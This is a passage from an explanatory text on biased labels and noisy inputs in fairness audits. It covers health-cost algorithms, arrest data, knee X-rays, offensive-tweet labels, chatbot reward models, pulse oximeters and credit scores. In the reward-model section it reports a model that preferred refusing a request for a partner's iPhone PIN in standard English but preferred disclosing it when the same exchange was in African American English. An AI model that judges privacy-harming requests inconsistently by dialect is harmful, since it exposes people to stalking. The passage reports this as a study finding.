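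Retraining the model gives a better idea of the effect of changing the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each to predict a different label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
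|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, with no fairness constraint and no change to the inputs. The patients selected using the illness label accounted for a somewhat smaller share of total spending, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money.

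Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the number of enrollees at each score level but chosen them at random, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers had access to all the algorithm's inputs and predictions, which outsiders seldom get, so similar faults in other commercial tools could easily go unnoticed.

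### Arrests in place of offences

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but tools such as COMPAS learn from rearrests. Many critics expect this label to exaggerate offending by Black people, and there is good reason to expect this for drug crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

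Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as a safer label, since police have less freedom to ignore a violent offence. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent offences in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender whom the police had recorded as Black or white. The records include offences that led to no arrest, so they provide a second measurement. The table gives the share of offences that ended in an arrest:

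| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Contrary to the usual expectation, arrests for robbery and assault in these data miss more of the offences that police attributed to Black offenders than of those attributed to white offenders. Comparing arrests for these two crimes would therefore understate Black offending relative to white offending. The gap is small for rape and murder.

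Much of the gap comes from where offences happen. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so the state as a whole shows a 20-point gap. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

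Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police departments may also record crimes differently, and some places require officers to make an arrest in domestic violence cases.

The difference between the two cities is enough to make a perfect model look unfair. If 100 people are released from jail in each city and 40 of them each commit one simple assault that the police hear about, the arrest rates above imply about 22 arrests in Nashville and about 10 in Memphis. A model that flagged exactly those 40 people in each city would appear to make 18 false positives among the 78 people who were not arrested in Nashville (23%) and 30 among the 90 in Memphis (33%). An auditor who required equal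 false positive rates on the arrest label would tell the developer to flag fewer people in Memphis, where the label already misses most of the offenders.

A single correction for race would not repair the label, because the direction of the label bias depends on the crime, the place and the victim. After adjusting for the circumstances of each offence, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders in robberies, but only 3 or 4% higher in assaults. White offenders were usually more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. A tool that predicts rearrest for any offence combines all of these cases with drug arrests.

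### How few hidden offenders can change a verdict

Even when nobody knows how many offences go without an arrest, an analyst can ask how many would change an audit's conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova call a person who reoffends without being rearrested a *hidden recidivist*. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is wrongly arrested and that the labels of Black defendants are correct. Under these assumptions, α is the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists.

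Let r be the share of white defendants with a recorded rearrest, and h the share of the hidden recidivists whom the tool rated high risk. FPR and FNR are the recorded false positive and false negative rates. The true rates are

true FNR = [r × FNR + α(1 − h)] / (r + α)

true FPR = [(1 − r) × FPR − αh] / (1 − r − α)

The first formula adds the hidden recidivists to the recorded ones, and the second removes them from the recorded non-offenders. For white defendants in the COMPAS data, the recorded FNR is 48% and the recorded FPR is 23%. The true FNR is higher than recorded if the tool rated fewer than 52% of the hidden recidivists high risk, and the true FPR is lower than recorded if it rated more than 23% of them high risk.

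At least one of these conditions holds for any value of h. White defendants already had a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate than Black defendants, so counting hidden white recidivists must widen at least one of these gaps. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. If α were 12%, both groups would reoffend at the same rate, yet the gaps would be larger than the recorded ones for most values of h.

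The other defence of COMPAS was that its scores are equally well calibrated for rearrest in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues found that equal calibration could fail for reoffending if α were 4%, depending on which white defendants were the hidden recidivists. At 7%, the scores would fail the researchers' calibration test whichever defendants those were. A second test compares the groups at each of the ten score levels. Twenty hidden recidivists were enough for the scores to fail it if all had a score of 8, and 30 were enough when the researchers limited how many could share a score level.

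These numbers are for the worst case. Twenty unarrested offenders would probably not all have the same score, and a statistical test can detect a difference too small to matter to a court. The result shows that passing a calibration test on rearrests is weak evidence of calibration for offences, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is badly calibrated.

A risk score that fails a calibration test against arrest data could also be calibrated for actual offences if some reoffenders were never arrested. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it clearly overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but counting additional white reoffenders could only correct an overestimate.) The records showed 13,552 white reoffenders. If another 1,001 were never arrested, or 6.9% of the true total, the score could be calibrated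 for offences. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would then introduce a bias.

The assumption that the extra hidden offenders are white fits drug crimes. Police records for robbery and assault suggest the opposite, in which case the COMPAS results above would not apply. The method can allow for hidden recidivists in both groups, but the analyst still has to decide which errors are plausible.

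### X-ray grades and knee pain

Patients can sometimes provide the second measurement. Black patients with osteoarthritis, a disease in which joints wear down, report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the standard X-ray grade, the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, may miss some of the damage that causes pain in Black patients.

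Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested the second explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network on X-rays to predict each patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's standard severity grade. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43%.

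If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, for example, the gap would be about 9 points among patients with the same X-ray grade and a little under 6 among patients with the same score from the network.

The network's only input was the X-ray, so it must have used something in the image that the grade leaves out. This is evidence that some of the unexplained pain comes from inside the knee. But a network that can infer a patient's group from the image, as some models did in the earlier experiments, could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any extra damage. The evidence that the grade misses damage is stronger if the network's scores also track pain among patients of the same race.

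A fairness constraint based on the X-ray grade could not have revealed this problem. Suppose a hospital trained a model to copy radiologists' grades and required it to find the same share of severely graded knees in each group. The model could meet this requirement while still missing painful knees with low grades, because those knees would count as healthy in the test. These errors matter because doctors consider severity when deciding who should get treatment such as a knee replacement.

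*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses Pierson and colleagues' work as a case study because they built their model specifically to remedy a health disparity. The model helped to find a fault in a grade that people assign, whereas in the health-cost case researchers found the fault in a model that hospitals were already using.

### Ratings of African American English

Social media companies use models to detect abusive posts, and the labels usually come from paid crowd workers who read each post with no information about its author. The labels are meant to measure whether a post is offensive in context, which often depends on who is speaking. African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, includes expressions that its speakers use without hostility but outsiders may find rude. Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic language, gave "I saw his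 ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one with about 25,000 and the other with about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowd workers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 in the first collection and 0.35 in the second. Sap and colleagues then trained a model on each collection:

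| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: non-offensive tweets flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second collection: non-abusive tweets flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first model was more accurate on tweets in African American English, probably because it often predicted "offensive" and many of those tweets carried that label. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would miss this and conclude that the model worked better for African American English.

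Even the false positive rates in the table depend on the crowd workers' labels. Suppose 100 tweets in African American English are harmless, but crowd workers label 30 of them offensive. If a model flags 46% of the 70 labeled harmless and 90% of the 30 labeled offensive, it wrongly flags 59 tweets, but an auditor who trusts the labels counts only 32 mistakes. Requiring equal false positive rates would reduce the 32 but not the other 27. Requiring equal true positive rates could even force the model to flag those 27, because they count as correct detections when the labels are taken as true.

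The correlations don't prove that the labels are wrong, since the tweets in one dialect might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and acknowledged in a footnote that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which new crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another was told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

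When raters had no information about dialect or race, they marked tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when raters knew the dialect and 30.1% when they thought about race. The tweets were the same, so the original labels depended partly on the missing information. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because about three-quarters of the raters were white and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

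### Reward models for chatbots

Companies also use human ratings to train chatbots. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in those scores can affect what it learns. The construct is a quality such as helpfulness or safety, and the label is the rater's choice.

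In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They translated the prompts and answers from standard American English into African American English using grammar and spelling rules, assuming that people would still prefer the same answer. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN away when the same exchange was in African American English.

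All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard English versions of the answers. But the results were mixed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, that people had written or translated. Six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The tweets had no prompts, which is an unusual input for a reward model. The translation rules may have caused some of the effect in the first test. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of the two rule sets only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might give lower scores to awkward writing in any dialect.

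Later work makes a uniform penalty against African American English look less likely. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models on the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and did not consistently favor one dialect. Averaged over the models, standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, while African American English scored higher on logic and planning. In one family of models, the preference reversed after a further stage of training. When Yang scored single words without context, words found only in the African American English texts scored higher than words found only in the standard English texts.

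The two studies may disagree partly because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer, while Yang changed only the dialect of the question. A reward model could give lower scores to answers in African American English and still show no consistent change in its scores when only the question is in that dialect.

A small average bias is also poor evidence that a model is neutral. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models gave higher scores to text that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but also to text that followed stereotypes of gender and professions. These opposite biases cancelled out, so the overall bias score was near zero. Similarly, a developer who required equal average rewards for both dialects could miss penalties on one kind of task if they were offset by bonuses on another.

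Other models are more consistently biased toward standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight language models, and all of them were more likely to continue a text in standard English, even when it began in African American English. The models also gave different sentiment labels to the two dialect versions of a text in 15% to 53% of matched pairs. A company that used such a model to label its data would carry those differences into the new dataset.

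One likely cause is a shortage of examples. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference data used to train reward models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because filters remove it.

### When the better label is also a proxy

A sceptic could object that none of these studies observed the construct directly. Chronic conditions are a proxy for need, police reports for offending, reported pain for joint damage, and a primed rater's opinion for offensiveness. If two proxies disagree about a group, at least one mismeasures the construct, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

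The answer depends on what else is known about the errors in each measurement. In the health-cost study, a condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). Missed diagnoses would tend to make Black patients look healthier than they are. If so, the real gap in illness at a given score is larger than Obermeyer and colleagues found. The laboratory results also show that Black patients were sicker at a given score, and they don't depend on how a doctor codes a visit, although a patient still has to be tested.

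The objection is stronger when it concerns the programme's purpose. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care, but some may be too ill for it to help, while it could prevent a crisis in others with fewer conditions. Neither cost nor a count of illnesses measures that benefit. Measuring it would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

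Police records are a weaker second measurement because they share some of the faults of arrest data. A national survey of victims found that only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019 were reported to the police. If reporting differs between places or groups, the arrest rates in the table could be wrong for all offences, including unreported ones, taken together. The survey is another check because it doesn't depend on the police. For the violent crimes it covers, the racial mix of offenders whom victims describe roughly matches that of the people arrested. This is evidence against a large national bias in either direction, but opposite errors in different cities could cancel out in a national average.

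Reported pain is a special case because it is partly the construct itself. Patients are the best source on how much they suffer. But a surgeon needs to know whether a new knee would help, and reported pain is still a proxy for that. The best test would be whether patients with high scores from the network improve more after surgery.

People may disagree about what counts as offensive language. A platform could define an offensive post as one that would offend its intended audience, or one that would offend any reader, and the two definitions give different labels to the same tweet. People may also disagree about which dialect a chatbot should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. A reward model's preference for standard answers may therefore match that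 of some of those users. A model that refuses to reveal a PIN in one dialect but approves of revealing it in the other is harder to defend, since both versions ask for the same thing.

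## Field evidence of features that are noisier for one group

Health costs, arrests, X-ray grades and ratings of tweets were all used as labels. When the suspect data are an input instead, an analyst with good labels can check how well the input predicts them in each group. A difference may mean that the input is noisier for one group or that the outcome is harder to predict for that group. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations for blood oxygen readings, family histories and credit files. They have also checked admissions tests and found no bias against disadvantaged students.

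### Blood oxygen readings

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate what percentage of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs oxygen or a hospital bed. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate figure, so a sample taken within a few minutes of the reading can show whether the oximeter was accurate. The dangerous error is *occult hypoxemia*, in which the oximeter shows an acceptable level, typically 92% or more, but the blood sample shows less than 88%.

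Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to this error in 2020 with a study of nearly 50,000 paired readings from American hospitals. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study found occult hypoxemia more than three times as often in Black patients as in white patients (11.4% against 3.4%). It combines the study with 14 others, for a total of 732,505 paired readings. Black patients were 1.67 times as likely as white patients to have occult hypoxemia at some point, and 2.31 times as likely in any one pair of readings. The later studies therefore suggest a smaller gap in the same direction.

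The oximeter reading and the blood test describe the same blood at nearly the same time, so a difference in how ill the groups are can't by itself explain why the two disagree more often in one group. But these studies mostly used old hospital records, which seldom identify the oximeter and include paired readings only for patients whose doctors ordered a blood test. The studies also grouped patients by race, although the suspected cause is skin pigment.

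*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems. The researchers tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had given to Covid patients to use at home. At 24 intensive care units, staff took readings from 903 patients immediately before drawing blood, and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

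That small shift had a large effect on decisions. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true level was 92% or lower, the share with readings above 94% ranged, depending on the device model, from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin, as one would expect if all the readings were too high.

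### Overestimates and scatter

A doctor who knows that a reading is always one point too high can subtract the point. But when the error varies randomly from reading to reading, no adjustment can recover the lost information, as in the reliability model.

Three sets of results cover both kinds of error. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, studied 30,039 pairs of readings from American veterans outside intensive care. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* covers 9,023 pairs. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, use averages that Parr and colleagues pooled from recent studies. All errors are in percentage points of oxygen saturation.

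| | Average overestimate, Black / white | Standard deviation of the error, Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 4.0 / 2.3 | 7.3 / 6.6 |
| Children | 4.3 / 3.5 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Pooled studies | 1.16 / 0.44 | 4.48 / 3.80 |

The overestimate was larger for Black patients in all three, but the scatter was larger in only two. Martin and colleagues also found some loss of information, as the AUC for detecting low oxygen tended to fall as skin tone darkened. The AUC would stay the same if every reading in a group were too high by the same amount.

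Benner and colleagues give a formula that shows how much each kind of error matters. If μ is the average overestimate, σ the standard deviation of the error and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

chance that the true level is below 88% = 1 − Φ((reading − 88 − μ) / σ)

The first two rows of the table use the pooled figures. One of the other two gives Black patients the same average overestimate as white patients, and the other gives them the same scatter.

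| | Oximeter reads 94% | Oximeter reads 98% |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 7% | 0.6% |
| Black patients | 14% | 2.4% |
| Black patients, extra overestimate removed | 11% | 1.6% |
| Black patients, extra scatter removed | 10% | 1.0% |

Recalibration can achieve only the result in the third row, so at a reading of 94% it would close a little less than half of the gap. These figures are rough because the formula treats the error as constant across readings, but Martin and colleagues found that all five devices read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high.

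A hospital could instead use a different cut-off for each group. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes early work in which a target reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, but Black patients needed a target of 95%. A higher target catches more of the missed cases but also causes more false alarms. The college made the same trade-off when it lowered the cut-off for the group with the noisier exam.

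Valbuena and colleagues also tested whether one accurate reading makes later ones trustworthy. They looked at patients whose oximeter had agreed closely with a blood sample earlier in the day and now showed 92%. The chance that their true oxygen saturation was below 88% was 2.7% for white patients and 12.9% for Black patients. An error that was constant for each patient would have shown up in the earlier comparison, so this difference suggests that the error varies more from reading to reading for Black patients. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval for Black patients runs from below zero to 29%.

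The physics of the device may explain both errors. Benner and colleagues point out that the light-emitting diodes in ordinary oximeters produce a range of wavelengths. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more of the shorter ones, which raises the oxygen reading. Manufacturers calibrate oximeters mostly on people with light skin, so the devices overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Melanin is also unevenly distributed, so a slight movement of the clip changes the reading, and the change is larger in darker skin.

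A laser produces light of almost a single wavelength, which should prevent the shift. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the gap between people with dark skin and people with light skin appeared with ordinary sensors and almost disappeared with a prototype laser sensor. If a difference between the patients had caused the gap, changing the light source would not have shrunk it.

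Any clinical model that uses oximeter readings as an input would be affected by both errors. With accurate labels and information about skin tone, it could learn to correct the overestimate but not the scatter. If its label were also based on oximeter readings, such as "fell below 92% within a day", even the overestimate would go undetected, because the same device would produce both the input and the outcome used to check the prediction.

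### What regulators ask of oximeters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges oximeters by a single accuracy figure, the root mean square error, which must be no more than 2 to 3 percentage points. It combines the two kinds of error:

root mean square error = √(μ² + σ²)

This figure depends mostly on scatter. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, an average overestimate of one point raises the figure only from 2.5 to 2.7. So Martin and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the figure and skin tone, even though the rates of missed low oxygen differed greatly.

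In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter tests in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends testing each device on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and limits how much the average error may vary between skin tones. In April 2026 the FDA's website still listed the guidance as a draft, "not for implementation", and its recommendations would not be binding even if finalized. Healthcare Dive reported that the draft also excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, including many of those in pharmacies.

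Martin and colleagues consider the proposed limit too loose. At the oxygen levels they studied, it would allow the average error to vary by 1.5 points across most of the range of skin tones, about as much as in the worst of their five devices. The limit also applies only to the average error, so a device could meet it while giving more scattered readings on dark skin.

Earlier voluntary advice had a modest effect. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with diverse skin tones. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters for skin tone bias* reports on a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the advice.

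### Family history of cancer

Doctors ask about cancer in the family because people with an affected relative have a higher risk and may need earlier screening. The answer depends on what patients know and what doctors ask. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined how this affects predictions of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest white.

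Black participants were less likely than white participants to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). With age held constant, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants and did not raise them for Black participants.

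Zink and colleagues then compared two models that used standard risk factors such as age, screening history and lifestyle. The first model left out race, while the second included it and allowed the weight given to family history to differ by group. The table shows the odds of cancer in each model, relative to a white participant with no reported family history and the same other risk factors.

| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
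|---|---|---|
| Model without race, all participants | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Model with race, white participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Model with race, Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The model without race has to use one weight for everyone, 1.26, a compromise that fits neither group. It also underestimates Black participants' risk overall. The model with race fit the data better, and its predictions were better calibrated for both groups. It ranked people only slightly better, with the AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Adding the same amount to every Black participant's risk does not change their order, so the gain came from changes in the other weights, mainly the one on family history.

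The effect on screening was larger. If doctors flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those flagged would be Black under the model without race and 74.4% under the model with it. Across the whole sample, this means that adding race to the model would raise the share of Black participants flagged from about 48% to 54% and lower the share of white participants flagged from about 55% to 41%.

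Zink and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to family histories that go unreported more often among Black participants. Their results held when they adjusted for education, income and insurance, handled "don't know" answers in different ways, or used different definitions of the cancer outcome. This makes it less likely that a difference in circumstances or diagnosis explains the pattern.

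But missing reports alone probably have a small effect. Suppose that twice as many Black participants had an affected relative as reported one, and that such a relative raises the odds by 80%, as it does for white participants. About 6% of Black participants with no reported history would then have an affected relative. If the omissions were otherwise unrelated to risk, they would raise the average risk among them by about 5%, and the odds ratio for a reported history would fall only from 1.80 to about 1.71, well above the observed 1.02.

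The rest could come from chance, since the confidence interval for Black participants extends up to 1.34, or from reports that name the wrong relative or the wrong cancer. Omissions would also matter more if people who did not know their family history were at higher risk for other reasons, such as rarely seeing a doctor. Family history may also predict less in this group even when reported accurately. Checking the accuracy of the reports would require the relatives' own medical records.

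Unreported relatives could likewise explain only a few points of the 38% higher odds among Black participants with no reported history. Zink and colleagues mention unequal screening, access to care and environment as likely causes. Since few participants reported any family history, this general difference in risk must account for most of the change in who gets flagged. Their case for including race is therefore strong for this model, but it depends less on data quality than the paper's title suggests.

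The benefit of including race also depends on a reasonably accurate label. Zink and colleagues warn that including it may not help when a model predicts a biased outcome. In the health-cost case, for example, a model with race as an input could have learnt that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients and lowered Black patients' scores further.

### Credit scores and thin files

A credit score uses a borrower's record of earlier loans to predict whether they will fall seriously behind on payments. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether scores are less informative for ethnic minorities and people on low incomes. They used credit reports for 50 million Americans and focused on mortgage applicants. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

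Rejected applicants have no mortgage to repay, but leaving them out could distort the comparison because lenders don't reject people at random. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. More than 90% of rejected applicants had at least one such account. Among people who got a mortgage, 42% of those who fell behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. This substitute measure is informative, but it missed about two-thirds of the mortgage defaults.

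They used the AUC, here the chance that a person who repays has a better score than one who defaults, to distinguish noise from a systematic error. A systematic error that took 20 points off every minority applicant's score would not change the AUC within that group. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others, and 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for those with higher incomes. In the disadvantaged groups, default rates also fell less steeply as scores rose, which is the attenuation that noise produces.

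Simulations by Blattner and Nelson show that when groups differ in their underlying risk, noise can cause people with equal scores to default at different rates depending on their group, even without any systematic error. Earlier research had found this pattern, and many readers took it as a sign of bias.

They then investigated whether the scoring model or the data caused the loss. A single model might fit the majority better, either because it ignores differences between the groups or because it has fewer minority borrowers to learn from. Blattner and Nelson trained new models on 219 items from the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants. The table gives the AUC for their most accurate type of model on people left out of the training data:

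| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial credit score | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One new model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Training a separate model for each group did not close the gap. The two models used similar items in similar ways, so the borrower's group added little information.

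Much of the difficulty was that the files contained too little information. The commercial score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. If a careful borrower and a careless one each have a single recent credit card, their files look much the same, and separability theory implies that no algorithm can tell them apart without more information. Scores were also less informative for people who had defaulted before, another group in which minority and low-income applicants were over-represented.

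Differences in the kinds of credit files people had accounted for 46% of the AUC gap between minority and other applicants, and 53% of the gap between income groups. Most of the remainder came from people with no past defaults. Lenders may fail to report some borrowers' missed payments, which would be a measurement error. Blattner and Nelson tested one form of this error by adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, but the gap did not shrink.

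The other explanation is that a first default is harder to predict in these groups because their incomes are less stable. A sudden job loss can cause a default that no one could have predicted from last year's credit file. Blattner and Nelson found some evidence for this, since minority and low-income applicants with clean records were more likely to default later. They call all of these causes "data bias", but unstable income is a real difference in people's lives, and a more complete credit file would not remove it.

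### How much noise matters for loan decisions

A noisier score may not change many decisions, because lenders also consider factors such as income and deposit size. Blattner and Nelson therefore modelled a lender that combines the score with everything else it knows, allows for how noisy each source is, and approves applicants above a cut-off.

To estimate how much lenders know, the researchers compared typical borrowers with those who barely qualified for a loan. If lenders had no useful information, the two groups would default equally often. The researchers identified the second group by using regulators' periodic checks on whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas just before a check, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have turned down.

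In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. The estimates imply a reliability of about 0.87 for minority applicants and 0.98 for others. Blattner and Nelson then calculated what lenders would do if the scores were equally precise for both groups and nothing else changed:

| | Approval rate now | With equal precision | Gap in approval rates, now / then |
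|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 / 9.1 points |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 / 17.0 points |

Noise thus accounts for nearly half of the approval gap for minority applicants but less than a twentieth of the gap for low-income applicants. The paper's abstract, however, says disparities could fall by about half for "disadvantaged groups" in general. More precise scores would still help lenders choose among low-income applicants, mainly by reducing the number of loans to people who are too risky.

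These estimates come from a simplified model of the market in which lenders make no profit and both risk and noise are normally distributed. The figures for low-income applicants are also less certain, because the regulators' checks had a weaker effect on lending to them.

The noise can also sustain itself. When lenders reject someone because of a thin file, that person has no chance to build a thicker one, so their next score will be uninformative too. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better algorithms may not be enough, and that people need more chances to build a credit record.

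Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) present their findings in *Credit Scores* as contradicting this. They trained a machine-learning model on the credit records of a million households, using only information legally allowed in a credit score. Its AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used commercial score. The improvement was greatest for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because the model handled thin files and past defaults better.

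The two papers disagree less than this suggests. In Blattner and Nelson's table, the new model raised the AUC by 0.066 for minority applicants and 0.058 for others, which narrowed the gap between the groups only from 0.055 to 0.047. Albanesi and Vamossy show that commercial scores fail to use some of the information in thin files, but those files may also contain less information to begin with.

Better predictions also don't guarantee a better position for every group. Albanesi and Vamossy's model moved low-income borrowers up the ranking by about 4.5 percentiles relative to other borrowers. People in mostly Black and Hispanic areas moved up by about one percentile. But among mortgage borrowers, for whom the researchers knew each person's race, Black and Hispanic borrowers moved down by about one percentile.

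### Admissions tests at selective colleges

Critics of admissions tests argue that scores understate what disadvantaged students can do, since wealthier families can pay for tutors and repeat attempts. If so, disadvantaged students should get better college grades than other students with the same score. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy Plus Colleges* by comparing students' scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main admissions tests, with their first-year grades at several of the most selective American universities.

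They found that students from different backgrounds who had the same test score went on to get similar average grades. The scores also predicted first-year grades. Students with the highest possible score averaged 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than those who scored 25 out of 36 on the ACT or the equivalent on the SAT. School grades were much less predictive. According to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation, students with school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 differed by less than 0.1 points.

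Equal average grades at the same test score are evidence against a systematic error, but they don't directly measure how widely grades vary around the average. One group's grades could vary more, which would make the test less informative about individual members of that group.

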